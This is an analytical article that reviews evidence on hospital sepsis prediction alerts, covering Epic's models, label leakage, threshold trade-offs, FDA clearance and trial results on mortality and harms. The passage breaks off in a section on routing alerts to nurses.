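The best-known independent test of Epic's first version, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 7% of which involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model sent alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Specificity was 83% and positive predictive value 12%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021). The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

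Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses. The objection is fair with regard to false alarms, but a higher threshold would have made the model miss even more septic patients than the 67% it already missed.

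The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. The researchers considered this a poor result because it was only 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, while Epic described them as 183 people whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The model flagged 6,971 patients in all, so about one in 38 of them had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly.

The results at other hospitals varied. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% within a six-hour window and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Houston. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, where a good alert would be particularly useful, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis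 model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A later meta-analysis found an average AUROC of 0.65, and Epic responded that most of the studies in it had tested first-generation models, as TechTarget reported in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

### How clinicians' suspicion got into the score

Suppose a physician suspects at 2:00 that a patient has sepsis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. At 2:20 the software recalculates the patient's score, now with the antibiotic order as an input, and the score crosses the threshold. The physician then gets an alert about a condition she has already begun to treat. If the patient formally meets the criteria for sepsis at 3:00, a study will count that alert as a correct prediction made 40 minutes early.

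Researchers call this label leakage. It could enter Epic's first model in two ways, because the model used antibiotics as an input and Epic defined the start of sepsis in the training data as the time a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers on the 2021 validation, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that a model trained on that definition learns to find the cases clinicians find, at the time they find them. Singh also criticised Epic's use of billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, because billing varies between hospitals.

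Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the leak using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They took the highest score each patient had reached before a cutoff time, then moved the cutoff earlier to exclude later scores. In the last row below, the cutoff is the first order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

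| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 4.9% of patients had sepsis, so a positive predictive value of 5% before clinicians acted means that a flagged patient was hardly more likely to have sepsis than the average patient. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, clinicians placed one of those orders before the patient met the criteria.

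University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported results of 87%, 62% and 53%, which news reports presented as the model's accuracy. These figures are AUROCs, so 87% does not mean that the model was right about 87% of patients. The 53% comes from a separate analysis that excluded only scores calculated after a blood culture order. Excluding scores calculated after any sign of treatment gave a lower AUROC of 0.47.

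Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Early in a stay the record contains less data, and the illness may not show yet. Kamran and colleagues checked this with their own simple model, which used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By that comparison, more than half of Epic's drop between the last two rows of the table would have happened without any orders among the inputs. Leakage accounts for some of the rest, and perhaps for much of the Epic model's apparent strength over a whole stay. But removing clinicians' orders from a model probably won't be enough to make it find sepsis early.

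Epic responded in Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations using the same model in real workflows had reported that antibiotics were given about 40 minutes sooner and the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower. These results concern patients' outcomes, not how much the alert adds to what physicians already know. An alert that arrives after the first lactate order gives the physician little new information, but it might still speed up antibiotics, for example by bringing a nurse or pharmacist to the patient. Testing this requires a study of patients' outcomes, and the study behind the 44% figure only compared a hospital before and after it introduced the alert.

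### The second version

Epic's second sepsis model is better than its first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. Excluding scores from after clinicians had begun to act lowered the second model's AUROC only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the septic patients it caught, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the health system.

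False alarms were still common when Wong and colleagues set each system's threshold to catch 60% of septic patients, as only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The required score was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copies another's threshold could get very different results. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These made up 10% to 30% of septic patients. At Michigan, where the share was highest, catching 60% of the remaining septic patients means catching about 42% of everyone with sepsis.

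Testing a model while clinicians are receiving its alerts can also make it look more accurate than it is. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a physician to order both, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition. Wong and colleagues think this had little effect, because sepsis rates didn't change and all four systems had already been using the first version's alerts.

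Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area, without showing clinicians the scores. Over 198,494 visits, the AUROC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, 0.94 under a definition based on SEP-1, and 0.85 under the one federal health officials use for surveillance.

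The AUROC of 0.89 slightly overstates how well the model performs where it matters. About two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and many of those patients, such as someone with a sprained ankle, are fairly easy to score as low risk. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the group a hospital worries about most, the AUROC was 0.75.

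Dutta and colleagues also repeated the leakage test and concluded that accuracy didn't drop significantly. That holds for blood cultures and antibiotics, but when they removed scores calculated after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Another measure, which depends more on positive predictive value, improved. The second version seems to rely much less on clinicians' suspicion than the first, but it is too early to rule out any reliance.

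Results also depend on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version at Tufts Medicine without local tuning. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each patient once, and 24 when they counted each score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The second figure is closer to what a nurse experiences over a shift. Hospitals often reduce repeats by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first, as Wong and colleagues recommend. In the Tufts data, muting for eight hours lowered AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones.

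The choice of version still matters, because more than 100 organisations were using the original model in August 2025.

### The threshold, worked through for 1,000 admissions

If the first version performed as it did in Michigan,
its results for 1,000 admissions, 70 of them with sepsis, would be as follows. With a sensitivity of 33%, it would flag 23 of the 70 patients with sepsis and miss 47. With a specificity of 83%, it would also flag 158 of the 930 patients without sepsis (17%). Staff would receive 181 alerts, about 13% of them for patients who had sepsis.

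The table shows the same calculation for the second version. The two rows for Mass General Brigham show one model at two thresholds. The specificity in the last row is calculated from a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 20%.

| Model and setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan | 33% | 83% | 23 | 158 | 47 |
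| Second version, Michigan | 60% | 83% | 42 | 158 | 28 |
| Second version, Mass General Brigham, lower threshold | 82.4% | 80.7% | 58 | 179 | 12 |
| Second version, Mass General Brigham, higher threshold | 60% | 92.7% | 42 | 68 | 28 |

The two Michigan studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison between versions is rough. It still suggests that the newer model can find many more cases for the same number of false alarms. The Mass General Brigham rows probably overstate performance for admitted patients because so many of the people in that study went home.

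A better model can find more patients with sepsis and raise fewer false alarms, but lowering the threshold of an existing model finds more patients only by adding false alarms. At Mass General Brigham, moving from the higher to the lower threshold finds 16 more patients with sepsis and adds 111 false alarms, or about seven for each extra case.

### Matching the response to the alert

Whether seven false alarms are too many depends on what staff must do in response to each alert. If they must spend ten minutes checking the patient, the 111 extra false alarms take about 18 hours of staff time, or a little over an hour for each extra case. That seems reasonable for finding someone with a life-threatening illness. But if they must start antibiotics and fluids, 111 people get treatment they don't need.

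The same reasoning can be written as a rule. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged patient has sepsis, *B* the benefit of the response to a patient who has it, and *H* the harm or cost to one who doesn't. The response is worthwhile on average if:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

Suppose a hospital would accept 20 needless bedside checks to find one case. Then *B* is 20 times *H*, and a check is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 5%. If the hospital would accept only two needless courses of antibiotics for each patient treated sooner, *p* must be above 33% to justify treatment. These ratios are invented, and people will disagree about them. Under them, an alert that is right 13% of the time would easily justify a bedside check but would not justify antibiotics.

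Leakage makes the calculation less favourable, because an alert does little for a patient clinicians are already treating. In the 2021 Michigan data, 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, but only 2.6% had sepsis and were waiting too long for antibiotics. If only the latter group benefits, even the bedside check fails the 5% test. A hospital using such a model would need a quicker check, such as a nurse glancing at the chart, or a way to suppress alerts for patients already being treated.

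Dutta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a formal version of this method. The second model was useful only where false alarms have minor consequences. At every threshold, even the highest, no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis. An alert alone would therefore rarely justify calling sepsis "probable" under the guideline. "Possible" fits better, and for possible sepsis without shock, the guideline recommends investigation before antibiotics. For patients in shock, the reasons to hurry are the low blood pressure and suspected infection, which staff can see for themselves.

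A hospital can also set two thresholds, following Epic's distinction between a rapid response team and the nurses and physicians on a ward. A score above the lower threshold might put the patient on a list that a dedicated team reviews, while a score above the higher one might trigger an alert that interrupts the physician. In either case, a clinician should examine the patient before starting antibiotics. To choose the thresholds, the hospital will need to run the model silently on its own patients, as Mass General Brigham did, and repeat the test if it retrains the model.

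### What FDA clearance adds

On May 12, 2026, Bayesian Health announced that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its sepsis monitor. The company's announcement, carried by Health IT Outcomes as *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, describes it as the first cleared product to monitor every hospitalised patient continuously and flag sepsis before a clinician suspects it. Earlier cleared products were blood tests, or risk scores that use a blood test, which clinicians order only once they suspect sepsis. Most continuous monitors had been outside FDA oversight, and the agency's rule on decision support affects which of them need clearance.

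The company used the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Clearance means that the agency has reviewed the product for a stated use and that the company may sell it for that use. This gives a buyer some assurance that a vendor's information sheet does not, but the process does not require a trial showing that patients live longer. The announcement's claim that the risk of death is 18% lower when clinicians act on alerts in time comes from a 2022 study of TREWS that did not randomise patients.

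Clearance of Bayesian's monitor is not evidence about Epic's models. It also doesn't establish how the monitor will perform on a particular hospital's patients, or what staff should have to do when it sends an alert. Bayesian's own figures, from five hospitals, show a sensitivity of 82%, and physicians confirmed sepsis in about one in three flagged cases. That confirmation rate would be very good for an alert that prompts a bedside check. If the same alert started antibiotics automatically, about two of every three patients who received them would not have confirmed sepsis.

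## Judging whether alerts improve care and survival

An accurate alert helps a patient only if someone acts sooner because of it and the action does some good. Yasir Tarabichi, a physician at MetroHealth in Cleveland who led a trial of Epic's first sepsis model, said in Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* that a validation study measures how well the model performs, not whether a physician can do better with it.

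To find out whether physicians do better with an alert, researchers need to include patients whose clinicians didn't see it. In several of the best studies, the software scored every patient and recorded when the alert would have fired, but hid it for some of them. The researchers could then compare patients who had triggered the same alert. Comparing a hospital before and after it introduces an alert is less reliable. As Tarabichi (2021) pointed out in *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, recorded mortality from sepsis tends to fall over time anyway, perhaps partly because hospitals diagnose it more freely.

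### The largest trial

SCREEN, the biggest trial of sepsis alerts, covered 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021 (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*). The alert fired when a patient had at least two of the three qSOFA signs within 12 hours. The 2026 guideline ranks qSOFA below other screening scores.

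Both the nurse and the physician received the alert, and the hospitals supported it with training and feedback. According to NEJM Journal Watch, staff were supposed to acknowledge the alert, document their response and possibly act. The record system displayed suggested steps such as a lactate test, cultures, fluids and antibiotics, but the clinicians decided which ones the patient needed.

In this stepped-wedge trial, all 45 wards began with the alert hidden, and every two or three months the researchers made it visible in another five, in random order, until every ward had it. According to Critical Care Reviews' appraisal of *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days with the alert visible and 3.1% with it hidden. After the researchers adjusted for ward and period, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with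 the alert (risk ratio 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). That works out at one fewer death for every 206 patients screened.

It may seem odd that a 15% reduction can come out of two nearly identical death rates. The reason is that a stepped-wedge trial collects most of its unscreened patients early and most of its screened patients late. If patients become sicker in the meantime, the alert will look worse than it is. These invented figures show the effect:

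| Period | Alert hidden | Alert visible |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 224 deaths among 8,000 (2.8%) | 48 deaths among 2,000 (2.4%) |
| Late | 80 deaths among 2,000 (4.0%) | 272 deaths among 8,000 (3.4%) |
| Both | 304 deaths among 10,000 (3.0%) | 320 deaths among 10,000 (3.2%) |

In each period the alert cuts deaths by about 15%, but the combined totals make it look slightly harmful. Something similar probably happened in SCREEN, because the pandemic began partway through the trial. On admission, 11.8% of screened patients had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of unscreened patients, and more of the screened patients had weakened immune systems.

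Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticised the journal for publishing the result without discussing the tiny unadjusted difference or whether the benefit was large enough to matter to patients. It is fair to want both the adjusted and unadjusted differences, but the unadjusted one means little in a trial of this design. The adjustment's assumption that time affected all the wards in much the same way is a better reason for caution. During the pandemic, the hospitals set some wards aside for COVID-19 and turned others into intensive care units. The researchers excluded the converted wards for those periods, but this only partly solves the problem.

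The estimated benefit is also large for the amount of care that changed. Among flagged patients, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when the alert was visible, compared with 6.8% when it was hidden. For lactate tests the figures were 14.2% and 10.3%, and for new antibiotics at any time on the ward, 80.8% and 72.2%. The difference in antibiotics amounts to about 370 extra patients treated. One death avoided per 206 patients would mean about 143 lives saved, or nearly four for every ten of those extra patients, which is implausibly many for any antibiotic. Patients who would have had antibiotics anyway may have got them sooner. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality*, HealthManagement's account, suggests that better communication between nurses and physicians may also have helped. Still, if the alert did save lives, the true effect was probably smaller than 15%.

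### Trials in emergency departments

Tarabichi's trial tested a much lighter intervention. After running Epic's first model silently for nine months, MetroHealth randomised emergency patients by the last digit of an internal identity number. When a patient in one group crossed the threshold, a flag appeared on the department's tracking board and a pharmacist received a notification. For the other group, the software recorded the alert but showed nothing. The alert required no clicks and triggered no treatment automatically. The hospital had already standardised sepsis care for everyone, so the trial isolated the effect of the flag and the pharmacist.

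*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reported on 598 patients. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and 3.0 hours without it. According to Tarabichi's slides, physicians ordered antibiotics sooner after the alert (0.6 hours against 1.4), and patients received them sooner after the order (0.4 hours against 0.7). One would expect a pharmacist to help with the second step.

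Patients in the flagged group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days against 22.5. This measure combines deaths, length of stay and returns to hospital. All three were better in the flagged group, but none of the differences was clear on its own. By day 28, 6.0% of the flagged group had died, compared with 9.9% of the others, a gap of 14 deaths that could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether faster antibiotics produced the extra days out of hospital, since the correlation between time to antibiotics and those days was only −0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation.

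This is the model that performed poorly at Michigan. MetroHealth used it only in the emergency department, set a threshold of 5, and measured it against a different outcome. Even there, the alert came before antibiotics in only 54% of cases during the silent test. The pharmacist may have compensated for some of this, but this was one trial in one department.

A Thai trial by Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024) is consistent with this. It compared a machine-learning alert with standard care in a single emergency department, assigning patients in groups rather than individually. Al-Juhani and colleagues report that 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour of triage with the alert, and 60% without it. The size of this gap depends on the choice of cutoff. If many patients get antibiotics about an hour after triage, treating each of them a few minutes sooner can raise the percentage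 considerably.

Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department*, found that an alert made no difference to children's treatment. They introduced it in stages across four paediatric emergency departments to identify children who were likely to develop septic shock but did not yet have it. Among 1,331 visits where clinicians were concerned about sepsis, 39.0% of children with the alert and 38.9% without it received antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of that suspicion. The proportion who went on to shock didn't fall either. Staff still said they found the alert valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were using it six months later. Staff approval is therefore not enough to show that an alert improves care.

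### Trials on wards and in intensive care

Downing, Rolnick and colleagues (2019), in *Electronic health record-based clinical decision support alert for severe sepsis*, randomised 1,123 ward patients at Stanford to usual care or usual care plus an alert. Three hours after the alert fired, 35% of patients in the alert group had new antibiotic orders, compared with 37% of the control group. Deaths, transfers to intensive care and fluid volumes did not differ either. One possible reason is that the alert's criteria included physicians' orders, so the alert may often have fired for patients clinicians were already treating, as with Epic's first model.

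*Effect of a machine learning-based severe sepsis prediction algorithm on patient survival* (Shimabukuro, Barton and Feldman, 2017) is the smallest trial and has the most dramatic result. It included 142 patients in two intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. The existing rule-based detector monitored all of them, and a machine-learning model also monitored about half. When the model's score passed 80, the charge nurse received a phone call that gave no advice about treatment. A nurse then assessed the patient. If the nurse suspected sepsis, a physician also assessed the patient and ordered the bundle. In the control group, 16 of 75 patients died, compared with 6 of 67 in the group monitored by the model.

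There are several reasons not to base a policy on this trial. Two more deaths in the alert group would have made the difference in mortality statistically insignificant. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement. With the usual two-sided test, the main result, a shorter hospital stay, would have had a p-value of about 0.08, above the conventional cutoff. The corresponding author worked for Dascena, the company that developed the model.

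Mortality in the alert group was also roughly half that in the control group among patients with no recorded diagnosis of sepsis, the condition the alert was meant to detect. The published percentages correspond to 8 deaths among 20 patients with a sepsis diagnosis in the control group and 3 among 22 in the alert group. That leaves 8 deaths among 55 patients without the diagnosis in the control group and 3 among 45 in the alert group. Chance is the most likely explanation for the difference among patients without the diagnosis, and it may account for much of the difference among the septic patients too.

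*Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients* (Sjövall and Persson, 2022) describes a larger trial in Malmö that randomised 305 intensive-care patients to active alerts or standard care, but its main purpose was to check the model's accuracy.

### Adding the trials together

*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised studies with 3,409 septic patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with an alert, but the confidence interval ran from a 40% reduction to an 18% increase. In the four studies that reported time to antibiotics, patients with an alert received them about five minutes sooner on average. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend screening and urged guideline panels to reconsider.

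The review's search ended in June 2024, six months before SCREEN was published. SCREEN's estimate of 15% is almost the same as the review's and much more precise, so the case for alerts is now stronger than it was in the review, but it depends very heavily on this one trial.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, found that alerts reduced deaths, with less benefit in intensive care, where staff already watch patients closely. It combined randomised trials with non-randomised studies. The contrast between the two reviews is a reason to examine carefully what non-randomised studies can show.

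### Before-and-after studies

The University of California San Diego introduced its COMPOSER sepsis model in two emergency departments in December 2022. When a nurse opened the chart of a flagged patient, the alert listed the main reasons for the flag and offered three replies: no infection suspected, treatment or tests already under way, or will notify the physician immediately. Nurses chose to notify the physician in about 55% of cases and closed the chart without replying in about 6%. The model generated only about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse.

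Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 septic patients from before the model's launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. They reported a 17% relative fall in deaths and estimated that 22 more patients survived. Compliance with the sepsis bundle rose from 48% to 53%.

The 17% reduction in mortality is relative to a forecast. Mortality was 10.3% before the launch and 9.5% after it, a fall of 0.8 percentage points. The researchers' statistical model predicted that it would have risen to 11.4% without the alert, and they measured the benefit from that figure. More than half of the estimated effect therefore comes from the predicted rise. A rise was plausible, since the five months ran from December to April and septic patients tend to do worse in winter. But the predicted range extended down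 to 9.8%, just above the actual 9.5%. Mortality also fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, although bundle compliance rose at both. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group from the same months.

*A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Giannini, 2019) compared 22,280 patients at a Philadelphia hospital system during a period of silent alerts with 32,184 during a later period of live ones. Live alerts led to slightly more lactate tests and fluids, with no significant change in deaths. This comparison is better than COMPOSER's in one respect, because the software selected patients by the same rule in both periods. But as with COMPOSER, anything else that changed at the hospital between the periods could have affected the result.

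### Comparing prompt and slow responders

The best-known figure in favour of sepsis alerts comes from the TREWS system. Adams and colleagues (2022) analysed 6,877 septic patients that it had flagged at five hospitals. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an 18.7% lower risk of dying in hospital than those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. Al-Juhani and colleagues report that patients also received antibiotics about 1.8 hours sooner when clinicians responded promptly to the alert.

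Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study can't show what would have happened without one. It also has the same weakness as the SEP-1 compliance studies, because it compares patients whose clinicians responded quickly with patients whose clinicians didn't, and straightforward cases get faster care.

Suppose the software flags 1,000 patients with sepsis, and the speed of the response has no effect on who dies. Half have typical symptoms, such as fever and a cough, and 10% of them die. The other half have a confusing illness, and 20% of them die. Physicians confirm 80% of the typical cases within three hours but only 40% of the confusing ones. The prompt group then contains 400 typical and 200 confusing cases, with 80 deaths (13.3%). The slow group contains 100 typical and 300 confusing cases, with 70 deaths (17.5%). Mortality is 24% lower in the prompt group only because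 a smaller share of its patients have a confusing illness.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients, which would remove some of this effect, but they could not adjust for what a physician saw on entering the room. Staff may also hurry to the sickest patients, so the real benefit of a prompt response could be larger or smaller than 18.7%.

Using COMPOSER's data, Boussina and colleagues estimated that a typical patient would wait 7.7 hours for antibiotics if the nurse chose to notify the physician, and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. They suggest that notification helps explain the lower mortality. But nurses are more likely to notify the physician about patients who plainly have an infection, and those patients would probably have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

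*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) found that AI alerts consistently speed up care, but that most of the evidence that they save lives comes from non-randomised studies. The review does not average the TREWS and COMPOSER results because they measure different things.

A mandatory protocol that makes every physician confirm alerts quickly would not necessarily improve survival, even though patients in the TREWS study did better when physicians did so. In the invented example above, the rule would save no one, because it would only move the confusing cases into the group with prompt confirmation.

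### Pressing clinicians to finish the bundle

One trial, *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2024), did vary how strongly the system prompted clinicians. It enrolled patients after a clinician had acknowledged an alert and agreed that sepsis was likely. If a bundle step was still missing as its deadline approached, the system paged the responsible clinicians in some weeks but not in others. According to the ISRCTN trial registry, the researchers had piloted the pages at Massachusetts General Hospital and found no problem with alert fatigue.

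Among the 1,377 patients with a step missing, 22.7% received the whole bundle on time when clinicians were paged and 17.1% when they weren't. Mortality was 8.4% with paging and 8.3% without, but the trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile effect on deaths. Paging did increase on-time completion, though more than three-quarters of the patients whose clinicians were paged still did not get the full bundle in time.

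*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, describes a related study by Gallo and colleagues of an alert for general deterioration, in which a high score triggered a short meeting between nurse and physician. They compared patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who should have been almost equally ill. Escalations in care were 10.4 percentage points less common among patients above the threshold. The alert required the nurse and physician to discuss the patient but didn't prescribe a treatment. Patients below the threshold had neither the alert nor the meeting, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

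### What false and unnecessary alerts cost

In the reminder-page trial, clinicians stopped antibiotics within 48 hours in about a third of patients, and cultures were negative in more than two-thirds. Negative cultures are common in real sepsis, so they are weak evidence of unnecessary treatment. The early stopping is stronger evidence, and it happened even though a clinician had already judged each patient likely to have sepsis. An alert that started antibiotics before anyone had made that judgement would presumably lead to more unnecessary treatment.

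SCREEN has the fullest data on harm, and the picture is mixed:

| Outcome | Alert visible | Alert hidden | Adjusted change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 20% higher |
| Emergency "code blue" calls | 1.0% | 0.6% | 24% higher |
| *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics | 0.6% | 0.5% | 30% higher |
| New multidrug-resistant organisms | 1.8% | 2.0% | 12% lower |

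If the alert caused the increase in kidney treatment, it led to about seven extra cases per 1,000 patients, compared with about five deaths avoided. Most people would accept that trade, but hospitals should know they may be making it. It is also possible that patients who would otherwise have died lived long enough to need dialysis, or that the pandemic affected the result. According to HealthManagement, the additional code blue calls may not mean more cardiac arrests. Extra antibiotics don't easily explain both infection results, because heavier use should also increase resistance, and total days without antibiotics hardly differed.

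Tarabichi and colleagues found no increase in antibiotics or fluids, and Tarabichi's slides report no difference in *C. difficile* diagnoses. The trial had fewer than 300 patients in the alert group, so it would probably have missed a rise as small as the one in SCREEN. The COMPOSER study did not examine patients who were flagged but did not have sepsis, and these patients would suffer most of the harm from false alarms.

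None of these studies measured how much attention alerts took from other patients, and some could not have detected it. When a trial randomises individual patients in one department, the same nurses look after both groups. If they leave a man with chest pain to answer a false alarm, he may be in either group or in neither. SCREEN was better able to detect harm from distraction because it counted deaths among everyone admitted to the study wards, including patients who never set off an alert. Any deaths caused by distraction on those wards would have reduced the benefit it reported. This is reassuring about alerts like SCREEN's, which flagged roughly one patient in seven and left treatment to clinicians, but less so about alerts that fire more often or demand more work each time.

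### How binding the response was

The table lists the sepsis studies from the least binding response to the most. The order is approximate because a hospital's culture can make even a mild instruction feel compulsory.

| Study | What staff had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Tarabichi and colleagues | Nothing; a flag appeared and a pharmacist was notified | Antibiotics at 2.3 hours against 3.0 |
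| Downing and colleagues | Consider the alert; treatment optional | No difference |
| Kijpaisalratana and colleagues | Consider the alert; treatment optional | 68% against 60% treated within an hour |
| Scott and colleagues | Consider the alert; treatment optional | No difference |
| Giannini | Consider the alert; treatment optional | Slightly more tests and fluids, no clear change in deaths |
| Boussina and colleagues (COMPOSER) | Choose a reply, though nurses could close the chart without one | Deaths 17% below forecast |
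| Adams and colleagues (TREWS) | Confirm whether the patient had sepsis | Deaths 18.7% lower after prompt confirmation |
| Arabi and colleagues (SCREEN) | Acknowledge and document; treatment optional | Deaths 15% lower after adjustment |
| Shimabukuro and colleagues | Assess the patient; start the bundle if appropriate | 6 of 67 died, against 16 of 75 |
| *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* | Answer pages about missing steps, after agreeing that sepsis was likely | More complete bundles, same mortality |

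No study in the table required treatment as soon as the alert fired, and none compared mandatory and optional responses to the same alert. The results don't follow the order of the rows, and the detectors, patients and study designs differ so much that any pattern would be hard to interpret.

In SCREEN, clinicians were free to decline every treatment, and about 86% of flagged patients had no lactate test in the first 12 hours. Its results therefore don't support requiring nurses to start fluids when an alert fires. The closest evidence on mandatory treatment is the ProCESS trial, which found no clear advantage for a protocol over physicians' judgement, but it studied only patients already under treatment. Nobody has shown that an optional response is safer either, and some patients whose alerts go unanswered may be dying because staff aren't required to act.

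A trial could settle the question, but it would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 8.4% to 7.4%, it would need about 23,000 flagged patients. It would need more if it randomised whole wards, which it probably should, because a nurse can't easily follow different rules for patients in neighbouring beds. A single hospital could still learn something useful from a smaller trial that required treatment on some wards and only a bedside assessment on others. It could count how many patients without an infection received antibiotics and how many with heart or kidney failure were given too much fluid, and measure how long patients with sepsis waited for treatment.

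## Deciding who receives the alert

A hospital that has chosen a detector and a threshold must also decide whom the software notifies. The first person to receive an alert can often decide whether anyone else hears about it, and usually loses the most time if it is false. Hospitals use five main routes:

| First recipient | Who can decline | Speed | Who does the work of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
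| Treating physician | The physician, alone | Immediate, if the physician sees the message | The physician |
| Bedside nurse | The nurse can decline to pass it on; the physician can decline to treat | A quick look at the patient, then a wait for the physician | Mostly the nurse |
| Pharmacist | The physician; the pharmacist can only prompt | Mainly shortens the wait between order and dose | The pharmacist, and the physician if the pharmacist calls |
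| Central monitoring team | The physician, and the team if the hospital lets it filter alerts | Depends on reaching someone at the bedside | The team if it filters, bedside staff if it doesn't |
| Response team | The team, though the treating physician usually has the last word on treatment | Minutes, if the team is free | The team, and the ward staff who join it |

### Physicians and pharmacists

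Sending the alert to the treating physician takes the fewest steps, because the same person can examine the patient and then order treatment or decide against it. But Boussina and colleagues point out that an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once and may miss a message that appears only when someone opens the chart.

Physicians who do see such messages may have stopped reading them. A pop-up at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina used to fire more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications, according to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). When staff cancel so many alerts, a cancellation is poor evidence that anyone considered the patient.

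A pharmacist has less authority than a physician but may be easier to reach. The pharmacist in the MetroHealth trial may have helped patients get antibiotics sooner. A pharmacist can call the physician, suggest a drug and get the dose ready, but generally can't diagnose sepsis or start treatment without an order. Alerting the pharmacist therefore takes almost no authority away from the physician, who can decline by not ordering treatment. It also does little for a patient who needs to be examined in person.

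### Nurses as gatekeepers

The University of California San Diego sent COMPOSER's alerts to emergency nurses. Gabriel Wardi, one of the researchers, told the medical journalist Dorothy Brooks that nurses often have the most contact with patients, and that the hospital limits each nurse to four patients. A hospital whose nurses look after seven or eight patients has less reason to copy the arrangement.

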